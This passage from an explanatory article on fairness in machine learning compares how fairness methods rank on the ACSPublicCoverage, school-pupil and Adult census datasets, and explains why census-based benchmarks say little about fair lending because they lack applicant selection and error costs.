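Defrance and colleagues show that the best method can change even on a single dataset, depending on whether the user needs yes-or-no decisions or scores. They compared ten methods on ACSPublicCoverage, where an uncorrected predictor has an AUC of 81.2% and an accuracy of 78.8%. A method that sets separate cut-offs for each group reached parity in yes-or-no decisions with no loss of accuracy. When they judged parity on the scores instead, its AUC was only about 70%, while another method, which penalises unfair scores during training, kept the full 81.2%.

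Defrance and colleagues' most worrying result comes from a dataset of 856 school pupils that records both each pupil's actual result and a guess by people who were asked to predict it. They trained predictors on the guesses, which they assume to be more biased. Fairer predictors were less accurate when measured against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and actual school results can reflect bias too. But Adult has only one outcome per person, so nobody can run this check on it, and some of the accuracy that fair predictors lose there may be accuracy at reproducing unfair pay.

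All of these rankings are for group fairness. Defrance and colleagues leave causal fairness to future work, and none of the seven methods in Simson and colleagues' test uses a causal model. Rankings of causal methods are likely to be at least as unstable, since they also depend on the causal graph.

Adult is still widely used despite these problems. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it by 2021, and Simson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that studies still commonly focus on it and a few other datasets. Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset*, a documentation page for a fairness software library, calls it a popular benchmark but presents Ding and colleagues' data as the intended replacement. Studies of counterfactual fairness also continue to use Adult, including those by Robertson and colleagues in 2025 and by Zanna and colleagues and Valério and colleagues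 in 2026.

### A survey answer is nobody's decision

Ding and colleagues distinguish between using census data to study inequality, as social scientists do, and using it to compare methods, as fairness researchers do. When comparing methods, it matters less that nobody decided who in Adult would earn over $50,000, because the predictor's output stands in for the decision and the survey supplies realistic variables and correlations. A method that fails to remove the effect of sex under a given causal model of Adult would be a poor choice for a bank with similar data.

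It is harder to infer from a method's success on Adult that it would make lending fair. A bank's data cover only people who applied for a loan, and the bank learns about repayment only from those it approved. Who applies and who is approved could both depend on sex, and Adult has no counterpart to either form of selection. A bank that tested its method on a census sample would still have to examine who is missing from its own records.

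The census samples also don't record the consequences of a wrong prediction. Nothing happens to a woman who is wrongly predicted to earn less than $50,000, and neither kind of error is worse than the other. For a borrower, a wrong refusal may mean losing a house, while a wrong approval may mean a debt she can't repay. Which error a fair method should avoid depends on the loan, and the survey has no information about loans.
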